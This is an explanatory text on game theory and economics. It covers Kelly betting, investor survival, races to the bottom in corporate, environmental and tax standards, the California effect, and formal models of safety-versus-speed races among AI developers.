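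The election results in the 2009 study don't show what voters want, although its title describes voters as short-sighted. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports large national surveys in which most people supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and favoured candidates who offered it. Prevention measures on real ballots passed as often as other measures.

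Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not learn about prevention. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while few people hear about a flood wall until it fails. They cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Such legislators might not advertise their prevention work, and voters would then not know to reward them for it.

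If this is right, the problem is closer to Stein's than to impatience. Voters, like investors, may value the future but reward present results because those are what they can see. Publicizing prevention would then help more than urging voters to think ahead. But people may overstate their support for prevention in surveys.

### Why the highest expected gain can lose

Choosing the option with the highest expected gain each time can lead to losses in the long run. Suppose a player stakes all her money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases it by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. If she starts with $100, she has either $150 or $60 after one round. The average is $105, so the average grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, leave her with $100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90. A player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails therefore loses about 5% a round.

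| Rounds | Average wealth | Typical wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 20 | $265 | $35 | 25% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

A few enormous winners account for the high average. The physicist Ole Peters has used this bet to argue that economists rely too much on averages across many players, when each person experiences only one sequence of tosses.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake in such cases. His rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest growth in the long run. If the player stakes a fraction *f* of her money, the quantity to maximise is

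½ × ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + ½ × ln(1 − 0.4*f*)

which is highest when *f* is one quarter. A head and a tail then multiply her wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and after 100 rounds she typically has 186 dollars. If she stakes half, a head and a tail cancel out, and if she stakes more than half, she typically shrinks. Yet every extra dollar staked adds five cents to the expected gain, so someone who maximises expected gain stakes everything.

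Whether selection favours Kelly's rule depends on whether those who follow a rule all do well or badly together. Suppose a bold type of plant multiplies by 1.5 in good conditions and 0.6 in equally likely bad ones, while a cautious type multiplies by 1.125 or 0.9. If conditions vary independently from plant to plant, a large population of the bold type grows by 5% a generation and the cautious type by only 1.25%. If the same weather hits every plant, the bold type shrinks by about 5% a generation while the cautious type grows by 0.6%. Some desert plants keep part of their seed dormant even in wet years, which makes sense if a drought would kill every seedling at once. Banks that all hold the same assets also do well or badly together, so a strategy that looks best in an average year may bankrupt most of the banks using it in a bad one.

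### Which investors survive?

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked in 1992 which investors end up with a market's wealth. A simple betting market illustrates their reasoning. Each day has a 60% chance of rain, and the bettors share all the money in proportion to what each put on the correct outcome. Ann knows the odds and puts 60% of her money on rain and 40% on dry weather. Bob puts half on each.

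Ann's wealth relative to Bob's rises by 20% on rainy days and falls by 20% on dry days. Rainy days are more common, so she gains on him by about 2% a day. If they start equal, she typically owns 88% of their combined wealth after 100 days.

Suppose Ann also spends 5% of her wealth each day and Bob only 2%. Bob's lower spending outweighs his worse forecasts, and after 100 days he typically owns 75%. Even without differences in spending, accurate beliefs don't guarantee survival. Carol also knows the odds, but she puts everything on the bet with the highest expected return, so she has nothing left to bet after her first loss.

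Blume and Easley found that among investors who save at the same rate, those who follow Kelly's rule with accurate beliefs take over. An accurate investor with a different taste for risk may lose to someone whose mistakes happen to bring him closer to the rule. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, let investors choose how much to save. If investors plan well and can trade against every risk, and the economy's total wealth stays within bounds, their taste for risk no longer affects who survives. The survivors are the most accurate of equally patient investors, or the most patient of equally accurate ones. This result can fail where investors can't trade against every risk. For example, someone who wrongly fears disaster may save so much that he outlasts better forecasters.

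These results also assume that investors can stay in the market long enough for small advantages to add up. If Ann and Bob save equally, she still has a 37% chance of being behind him after ten days. If they managed other people's money, and clients then moved it to whoever was ahead, Ann would lose her clients in those cases. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described a similar problem in 1997. A fund that bets on a mispriced asset returning to its correct value may lose its clients when the price moves further from that value, even though this makes the bet more attractive.

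Whether a market selects for patience therefore depends largely on who can withdraw the money, and when. Venture capital funds commonly lock up their investors' money for about ten years, so they can wait for a young firm to make a profit. A lock-up also protects bad managers, and waiting longer doesn't reliably expose them. Even after 100 days, Bob would be ahead of Ann almost one time in five.

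## When does competition lower standards, and when does it raise them?

Competition lowers standards when a firm or government gains by being laxer than its rivals, and raises them when strictness wins customers or gives access to a market. In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers a standard to keep up with the others, and all of them end up worse off by their own judgment.

### Two games that look alike

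Suppose two neighbouring jurisdictions each choose strict or lax pollution rules. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Neighbour is strict | Neighbour is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 3 | 1 |
| **Lax, first game** | 4 | 2 |
| **Lax, second game** | 2.5 | 2 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two fish farms, so both jurisdictions choose lax rules and each gets 2 instead of 3.

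The second game differs in one number. A jurisdiction that is lax alone now gets only 2.5, perhaps because the firms it attracts bring more smoke than jobs. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. If *p* is the probability that the neighbour is strict, strict rules pay when

3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) ≥ 2.5*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*),

which holds when *p* is at least two thirds. A jurisdiction that thinks its neighbour equally likely to go either way will therefore choose lax rules, even though both would be better off strict.

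Assurance can be enough to keep standards high in the second game. If inspectors can show each side that the other is strict, neither gains by relaxing. In the first game, a jurisdiction that learns its neighbour is strict can still gain by relaxing, so the agreement needs a penalty of more than 1 for lax rules, or some other change to the payoffs.

A guarantee has the same limits. Suppose a central government promises to raise the payoff of any jurisdiction that is strict alone from 1 to 2.1. In the second game, each jurisdiction then does better with strict rules whatever its neighbour does, so both adopt them and the government never has to pay. In the first game, each jurisdiction still does better with lax rules when the other is strict.

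Assurance gets harder with more players. Suppose a jurisdiction has ten neighbours, and a single lax one is enough to draw its businesses away. For strict rules to be its better choice, there must be at least a two-thirds chance that all ten are strict. If the neighbours decide independently, each must be about 96% likely to be strict. Both games can end with lax rules everywhere, so that outcome doesn't show which game the governments are playing.

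### Company charters

American companies can choose which state's law governs the relations between their managers and shareholders by incorporating in that state, wherever their offices are. They pay the state a fee for this. Most large listed companies choose Delaware, and according to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014), these fees supplied an average of 17% of the state's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000.

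In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary called the competition among US states for incorporations a "race for the bottom". He argued that managers choose where to incorporate, so states compete by offering laws that suit managers at shareholders' expense. Delaware gains from this race, so it differs from the prisoner's dilemma between two polluting jurisdictions, in which both end up worse off.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the capital market. If a state's law lets managers exploit shareholders, investors will pay less for the shares of companies incorporated there. Those companies then pay more to raise money and are cheaper to take over, and a buyer may replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose laws that shareholders like, and states should compete to offer such laws.

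Researchers have tested the two views by measuring how a company's share price changes when it announces a move to another state. Romano counts eight such studies, all of which found that prices rose more than expected, by 1.28% on average. Companies often move when they have new business plans, which could themselves raise the price, but Romano's own earlier study found no significant difference between moves made for different purposes. Romano has long defended competition between states, so her reading of the evidence is not neutral.

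Comparisons between Delaware companies and others are less favourable to her side. Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) compared companies by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware companies scored higher, by about 5% according to Romano's summary. But Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found the advantage only among small companies and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no advantage in any year to 2002. Francis's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) reported evidence suggesting a negative effect.

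Nevada is perhaps a better test of Cary's claim, because a 2001 reform there shielded directors and officers from much of their liability. In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, Eldar (2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada lowers share prices. He cites a study in which companies incorporated in Nevada had a higher Tobin's Q than those incorporated elsewhere, including Delaware. But companies choose where to incorporate, so the difference may reflect which companies choose Nevada rather than the effect of its law.

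The clearest harm to shareholders comes from laws against hostile takeovers, which protect managers from the threat that Winter's argument relied on. Romano notes that Delaware adopted such laws late and in milder forms, while other states often passed them at the request of a local company that feared a bid. When Pennsylvania passed an especially harsh one, share prices fell. Institutional investors then pressed companies to opt out, and most listed companies covered by the law did.

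The evidence is against the strong form of Cary's claim, since nobody has found that companies lose much value by moving to Delaware. But these studies compare states with one another, so Delaware could still come out well if every state's law had come to favour managers. Romano answers that Congress would probably do no better, because managers lobby there too and its takeover law of the 1960s also favoured them. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubt that other states seriously compete with Delaware. Romano replies that they compete defensively, by updating their laws to keep local companies from leaving.

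### Environmental and labour standards

Even in theory, competition for business need not produce lax environmental rules. Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), modelled local governments that use a tax on capital and a pollution standard to attract industry and raise wages. In their model, if residents are alike and the majority decides, each government sets no tax on capital and chooses the pollution standard that is best for society.

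The reason is that the same people get the wages and breathe the smoke. Suppose a town could attract a factory by relaxing its rules. Wages would rise by $1 million a year in total, but the smoke would do $1.5 million of damage. The residents would vote against it. Three changes could reverse the vote:

- The town collects $0.7 million in tax from the factory. The residents now gain $1.7 million, although the tax may only be money that another town has lost.
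- Two thirds of the smoke blows into the next town. The residents then suffer only $0.5 million of the damage.
- Most voters work at the factory, while the retired people who live beside it are a minority.

There is good evidence that regulation can move polluting production to places with weaker rules, which economists call pollution havens. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found in 2008 that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most between 1977 and 1986 also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that after the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, battery recycling shifted to Mexico and low birth weight became more common near the Mexican plants.

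These studies show that firms respond to standards, but a race to the bottom also requires governments to lower standards in response to each other. David Konisky reported in 2007 that American states adjust their environmental enforcement to that of the states they compete with, upwards as well as downwards.

The evidence on labour standards is similar. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that a country's labour standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, perhaps because a government can quietly stop sending inspectors. The same link means that standards can also rise together. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash found in 2009 that developing countries had stronger labour laws when they exported to countries where workers had stronger rights.

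### Corporate tax

Corporate tax competition comes closer to a race to the bottom. The average statutory rate across the countries that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s. Revenue held up better than rates, partly because profits grew and governments cut deductions.

Small countries have the most to gain from undercutting other countries' tax rates. Suppose a small country whose companies make $1 billion in profits cuts its tax rate from 30% to 10%. If this attracts another $9 billion of profits from abroad, its revenue rises from $300 million to $1 billion. A large country with $500 billion of profits would lose $100 billion by making the same cut, and would have to attract another $1 trillion of profits to make up for it.

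The global minimum tax, which more than 130 jurisdictions agreed in 2021, aims to remove the gain from undercutting. It sets a minimum of 15% for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros. Three rules enforce it:

1. A low-tax country can charge a domestic top-up tax that brings these groups up to 15%.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect the difference under the income inclusion rule.
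3. If the home country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

In the example, the foreign companies would owe roughly another 5% on their $9 billion, or $450 million. The small country can no longer save them this money by keeping its rate at 10%, so it may as well collect the money itself. The scheme could work even if tax competition is a prisoner's dilemma, because no government has to trust the others to keep their rates high.

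In 2026 the scheme has a large exception. Groups with an American parent are now exempt from the second and third rules, following a G7 deal in June 2025 (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). The stated reason is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The accounting network RSM reports that 147 jurisdictions agreed to the package, and that on 5 January 2026 only the United States qualified for the exemption.

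Low-tax countries can still charge American groups a domestic top-up tax, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes a renewed commitment to give these taxes priority. But if a low-tax country doesn't charge one, other countries can no longer collect the difference under the second and third rules, and only America's own tax on foreign profits limits how much the group saves. So a country that mainly wants to attract American companies has regained some of its incentive to undercut other countries' taxes.

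### The California effect

Trade can also pull standards upwards. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state whose strict limits on car emissions led others to tighten theirs. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, describe how it can spread between countries:

1. A large market bans cars that pollute too much, including imported ones.
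2. Foreign carmakers redesign their cars so that they can keep selling there.
3. They would like to sell the same design at home, because one large production run is cheaper than two small ones. But cleaner cars cost more to make, so local rivals with dirtier cars can undercut them.
4. They therefore lobby their own government for stricter rules, which also burden rivals who lack the technology.

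In the 1980s, for example, German carmakers already built cars that met strict American limits. This made it easier for the German government to press for stricter limits across the European Community, where some rival carmakers were less prepared.

In the payoff table, the large market raises the payoff from being strict alone. If a jurisdiction gets 2.5 from being strict alone and 2.5 from being lax alone, it does better with strict rules whatever its neighbour does, so it needs neither a penalty for being lax nor assurance that its neighbour will be strict.

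Perkins and Neumayer tested the idea on up to 147 countries, leaving out the developed ones. They graded each country's car-emission rules from 0 to 4 on the European scale, and measured how many cars and parts it exported to countries with strict rules. In 2008, countries that exported more to strict markets had stricter rules themselves. Countries one standard deviation higher on this export measure had about 90% higher odds of having rules one grade stricter. The link also appeared when they followed countries over time. It could partly reflect governments copying their trading partners, rather than lobbying by exporters.

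There is better evidence that a policy in one country can change products in another. In *Global Policy Spillovers*, Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026) studied a Japanese subsidy, begun in 2009, that paid buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 if their new car beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. Japanese carmakers sold some models in both Japan and the United States, and others only in the United States. Before the subsidy, the fuel economy of the cars sold in the United States had followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, the models also sold in Japan improved by 8.65% relative to the others. American carmakers sold very few cars in Japan, and their models showed no such effect.

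The effect was larger for models built mainly in one place, as we would expect if carmakers were saving money by sharing a design. Ito and colleagues estimate that fuel economy rose by 25.2% in Japan, about three times as much as in the United States, so carmakers didn't simply sell the Japanese version everywhere. The Japanese figure is less certain than the American one, because it compares cars in Japan with cars in another country.

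Americans buy more of the affected models and drive much further, so the smaller improvement in the United States saved more fuel. Ito and colleagues calculate that the total cut in carbon dioxide emissions was 5.42 times the cut in Japan alone, or 4.04 times after allowing for how competing carmakers respond. The policy was a subsidy rather than a ban, and the study doesn't show that the policy changed any American rule. The study supports the step in Vogel's argument where firms share designs, but not the step where they lobby for stricter laws.

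The mechanism applies mainly to product standards, such as limits on what a car emits, rather than process standards, such as limits on what the car factory emits. A clean factory doesn't make the car any more acceptable to a foreign regulator who tests only the car, so an exporter has less reason to want strict rules for factories at home. Perkins and Neumayer accept that the case for a race to the bottom is stronger for process standards. California's influence also seems to have been narrower than the term "California effect" suggests. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at overall spending on pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California".

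### Buyers who can see quality, and firms that pay for harm

Competition can raise standards without a regulator if buyers can tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a safe toy costs $8 to make and an unsafe one costs $5. Parents value a toy at $12, but the unsafe one does an average of $6 of harm to their children, so it is worth only $6. If parents can see the difference, a firm that sells safe toys for $9 offers them a gain of $3, which the maker of unsafe toys can't match without selling below cost. If they can't, both toys sell at the same price, and the maker of unsafe toys earns $3 more on each one. The makers of safe toys may then go out of business, even though every parent would have paid the extra $3 for a safe toy.

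Publishing inspection results can help competition raise standards. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and customers became more responsive to hygiene. They also reported fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and attributed that fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. Restaurants may have improved what inspectors scored without making their food much safer.

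Liability works even when buyers can't see quality. If the toymaker must pay for the harm, the unsafe toy costs it $11 in all, while the safe one still costs $8. But if the toymaker would go bankrupt after paying a third of the claims, it expects to pay only $2 per toy, which makes the unsafe toy cheaper again at $7. Liability is also weak when the harm appears decades later or when victims can't prove who caused it.

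### What separates the two outcomes

Four conditions do most to decide which way competition pushes a standard.

| | Standards tend to fall when | Standards tend to rise when |
|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the harm?** | it falls on outsiders, such as people downwind | it falls on those who choose the standard, or they must pay for it |
| **Is quality visible?** | buyers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one | buyers can compare products before they pay |
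| **Who can leave?** | capital can leave a strict jurisdiction | customers or investors can leave a firm that harms them |
| **Does a large market set the rule?** | firms can sell there however they produce | firms must meet its standard to sell there |

The ability to leave can therefore raise or lower standards, depending on whether the people who can leave are the ones low standards would hurt. Winter's argument depends on investors being able to sell their shares, and it works because bad law would hurt those investors. When a factory leaves a town with strict pollution rules, its owners avoid the cost of complying, while the people who breathe its smoke usually stay.

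The conditions can also conflict. Car buyers can compare fuel economy, but most of the harm from carbon dioxide falls on other people, so buyers have only a partial reason to choose a cleaner car. A large market also does little to raise standards elsewhere if firms can cheaply make a separate version for it. Carmakers often sell similar engines in many countries but fit cheaper catalytic converters where the rules are lax.

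A large market can sometimes influence how imported goods are made, as well as the goods themselves. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and several other goods, based on the emissions from making them. Importers owe less on steel from cleaner plants, and a foreign government can reduce the charge on its country's exports by putting its own price on carbon. But an exporter can send steel from its cleanest plant to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which would lower the charge without lowering total emissions.

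## What do game-theory models say about races to build powerful AI?

In most game-theory models of AI races, rivals take more risk than they would if they could decide together. The models differ on what would prevent this. In some, rivals are more careful when they know less about each other, while in others they can slow down only if they can watch each other. These results conflict mainly because the models assume different things about who suffers in a disaster, whether rivals can respond to each other, and what they can see.

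### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
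3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know neither team's capability. They face the same choice, so in equilibrium both pick the same *s* and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *ε* × *se*/*μ*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/2. The two balance when

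*s* = *μ* / (2*e*)

or at full safety if that is more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both had chosen full safety, each would still have won half the time, with no risk at all.

With *n* teams the answer becomes *μ* / (*ne*). Each team now wins less often, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI, while cutting safety still buys the same extra chance of winning. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

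| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in two ways. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes more risk, and it sometimes wins because the other teams are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ, which also limits its expected payoff to less than *s* − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The leader is therefore secure only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. If the gap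 is 0.1 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and disaster follows nine times in ten.

Extra teams and extra information can each make the race safer. In the second row of the table, the risk is lower when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. When skill matters a lot and capabilities are private, adding teams can also lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

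Each team in this model makes one choice, and the winner takes the whole prize. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026) keep the single choice but add market structure, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*. Market structure could matter a good deal, because a team has less reason to gamble on coming first if the runner-up keeps half the customers.

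### Luck, laggards and safer technology

The team with the best score always wins in Armstrong's model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the weaker of two states sometimes win. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

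where *m* is how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50.

Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, because cutting safety then increases the chance of winning by more. If capabilities are published, two states may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races (*m* above about 6 in their main example). So Armstrong's warning about public information depends on progress being fairly predictable. States that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as states that know more.

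In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then controls only part of the total risk, so it gains less from being careful, and both choose less safety.

The historical examples in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper fit its model loosely. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper presents this as a race made worse by private information, and the space race after the Soviet satellite Sputnik as one made worse by public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate the model, and the cases show more clearly how hard a state raced than how much safety it gave up.

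*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race over multiple periods. Two states learn about a technology at an uncertain pace. In each period, they can wait, deploy a weaker version that they understand, or deploy the strongest version they can build. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, but if there is a disaster, both states receive −1.

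The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys the technology before understanding it, because it probably won't win otherwise. In that case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, since a state that is level with its rival has a fair chance of winning without gambling. This is the reverse of Armstrong's public-information case, where close races are the most dangerous.

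The draft also shows how safety research can raise the total risk of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each deployment of the strongest version has a 21% chance of causing disaster. In the safest equilibrium, both states wait while one is ahead, and deploy only the weaker version once they are level. If research cuts that chance to 16%, the only equilibrium has both states deploying the strongest version from the start, and the total risk rises. Larger improvements eventually reduce the total risk, because the states are already deploying the strongest version and cannot become less cautious.

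*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal that might end a race. The leader shares other technical discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The deal can sometimes last without outside enforcement because each side would lose something by breaking it.

### When carelessness harms only the careless

The Anh Han and colleagues use an evolutionary model, in which developers copy whoever does well instead of working out the best choice. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a fixed number of steps to win a prize. Safe developers give up some of their payoff to take precautions and advance one step a round. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and advance faster, but risk a setback that ruins only themselves.

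A simple case shows when regulation would help. In this case, unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. The prize is close, and so large that the cost of safety hardly matters. Two developers who finish together split the prize. The table gives one developer's winnings per round, with the prize's value set equal to the number of rounds a safe developer needs to reach it.

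| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 1.5 × (1 − *p*) | 0.75 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* is below 33%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, so a rule requiring safe development makes them worse off. Between 33% and 67% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same rule helps both developers. Above 67% the game is a stag hunt. Imitation tends to favour the strategy that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe developers, which is unsafe development until *p* reaches 78%. Above 78%, safe development spreads without a rule.

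When the prize is far off, *To regulate or not* finds that developers may instead be more cautious than is good for them. In both cases, though, the calculation leaves out people who aren't developing AI. If an unsafe system's failure also hurts the public, the argument against regulation below 33% no longer holds.

Developers can also respond to what their rivals did in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, note that earlier models often omitted some of these conditional strategies. In their model, with strong selection, always acting unsafely does best when the maximum private risk is 10%. At 60%, the best strategy starts unsafe and then responds to the rival's last move, and at 90% the best strategy responds in the same way but starts safe. A developer's first move can therefore affect behaviour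 for many rounds.

### Fudenberg and Koh's moving safety threshold

In the models so far, safety is something a developer gives up to win. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down so that safety research can keep up, which is called pacing. The model, published in September 2026, works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds.
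2. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm can change *g*.
3. While the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, disaster arrives at some rate, called the hazard, which may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
4. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does, with *α* larger than *β*. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

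The calculation is simplest if the hazard is a constant *λ* anywhere above the threshold. Suppose two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If they pace together, both advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*), and there is no risk. Each firm is then worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

times its current profit. If they race together, profits grow at the full *α* − *β*, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so each firm is worth

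1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing together is better when the hazard per period, *λ*, is above (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.05, this threshold is 2.5%.

This comparison shows what the firms would choose together, but each firm chooses alone. A leader that slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth. If the rival slows too, the firm gets (1 − *g*)*β* of that back, because the rival's progress no longer eats into its profits as quickly. Pacing alone therefore costs more than pacing together, which produces two cutoffs and three regions:

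- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing isn't. Either firm would gain by racing ahead.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. A firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never does.

The lower cutoff is the same 2.5%, but exceeding it only makes pacing possible. Between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, much as in a stag hunt. The upper cutoff depends on *α* itself. If *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.15, it is 10%, so firms could be stuck racing at any hazard between 2.5% and 10%. If *α* is 0.06 and *β* is 0.01, it is only 3%. These regions are based on two patterns of play in which firms respond only to the current position, so other equilibria may exist even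 in the "only pacing" region.

When the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Faster safety progress and a higher hazard favour pacing. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm cares more about the dangerous later stages of a race.

Pacing also has to start early, because capabilities already above the threshold stay dangerous while firms wait for safety to catch up. With *r* at 0.10, *λ* at 5% and the other numbers unchanged, two tied firms will wait only if safety can catch up within about 4.6 periods. If it would take longer, both keep racing permanently.

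The firms in the model count only their own profits. When the chance of disaster is 2% a period, for example, they race, even though the chance of disaster within ten periods is 18%. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to others.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Firms usually have AI systems in-house that they haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. In their model, the capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

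Suppose each firm promises to pace for as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other breaks the promise. If one firm secretly races and its rival finds out after *L* periods, the racing firm will have a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms have the same top speed. A longer detection lag makes the lead larger and the promise more tempting to break.

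The table applies the formulas to the same example, with *r* at 0.10, *g* at 0.5, *α* at 0.20 and *β* at 0.15.

| Hazard per period | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 | 16.7 | racing | none |
| 3% | 13.3 | 12.5 | both | 0.9 periods |
| 5% | 13.3 | 10.0 | both | 4.7 periods |
| 8% | 13.3 | 7.7 | both | 14.0 periods |
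| 12% | 13.3 | 5.9 | pacing | any |

At a hazard of 3%, pacing is barely better than racing, so even a short head start makes cheating worthwhile. The last column uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, under which firms can also end up racing together at any hazard, so a short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies, such as staff from the research group METR, could in effect shorten the lag. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, a race could lengthen the lag and become harder to stop.

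Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, studies firms that can't start again once they stop. If each can see immediately when the other stops, competition may only slightly raise the technology level at which they stop. In one example, where technology lowers production costs, a firm whose rival never advances stops at a level of 0.51, and two competing firms go no higher than 0.59. But if each firm learns of the other's stop after a long enough delay, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

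Trust matters as well. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. They look at a case where the risk is high enough that each firm would stop immediately if the other did:

- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

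Faster detection can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust. If a firm will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection solves this problem, because a firm that stops first then has little time to fall behind.

### Which results carry over from one model to another?

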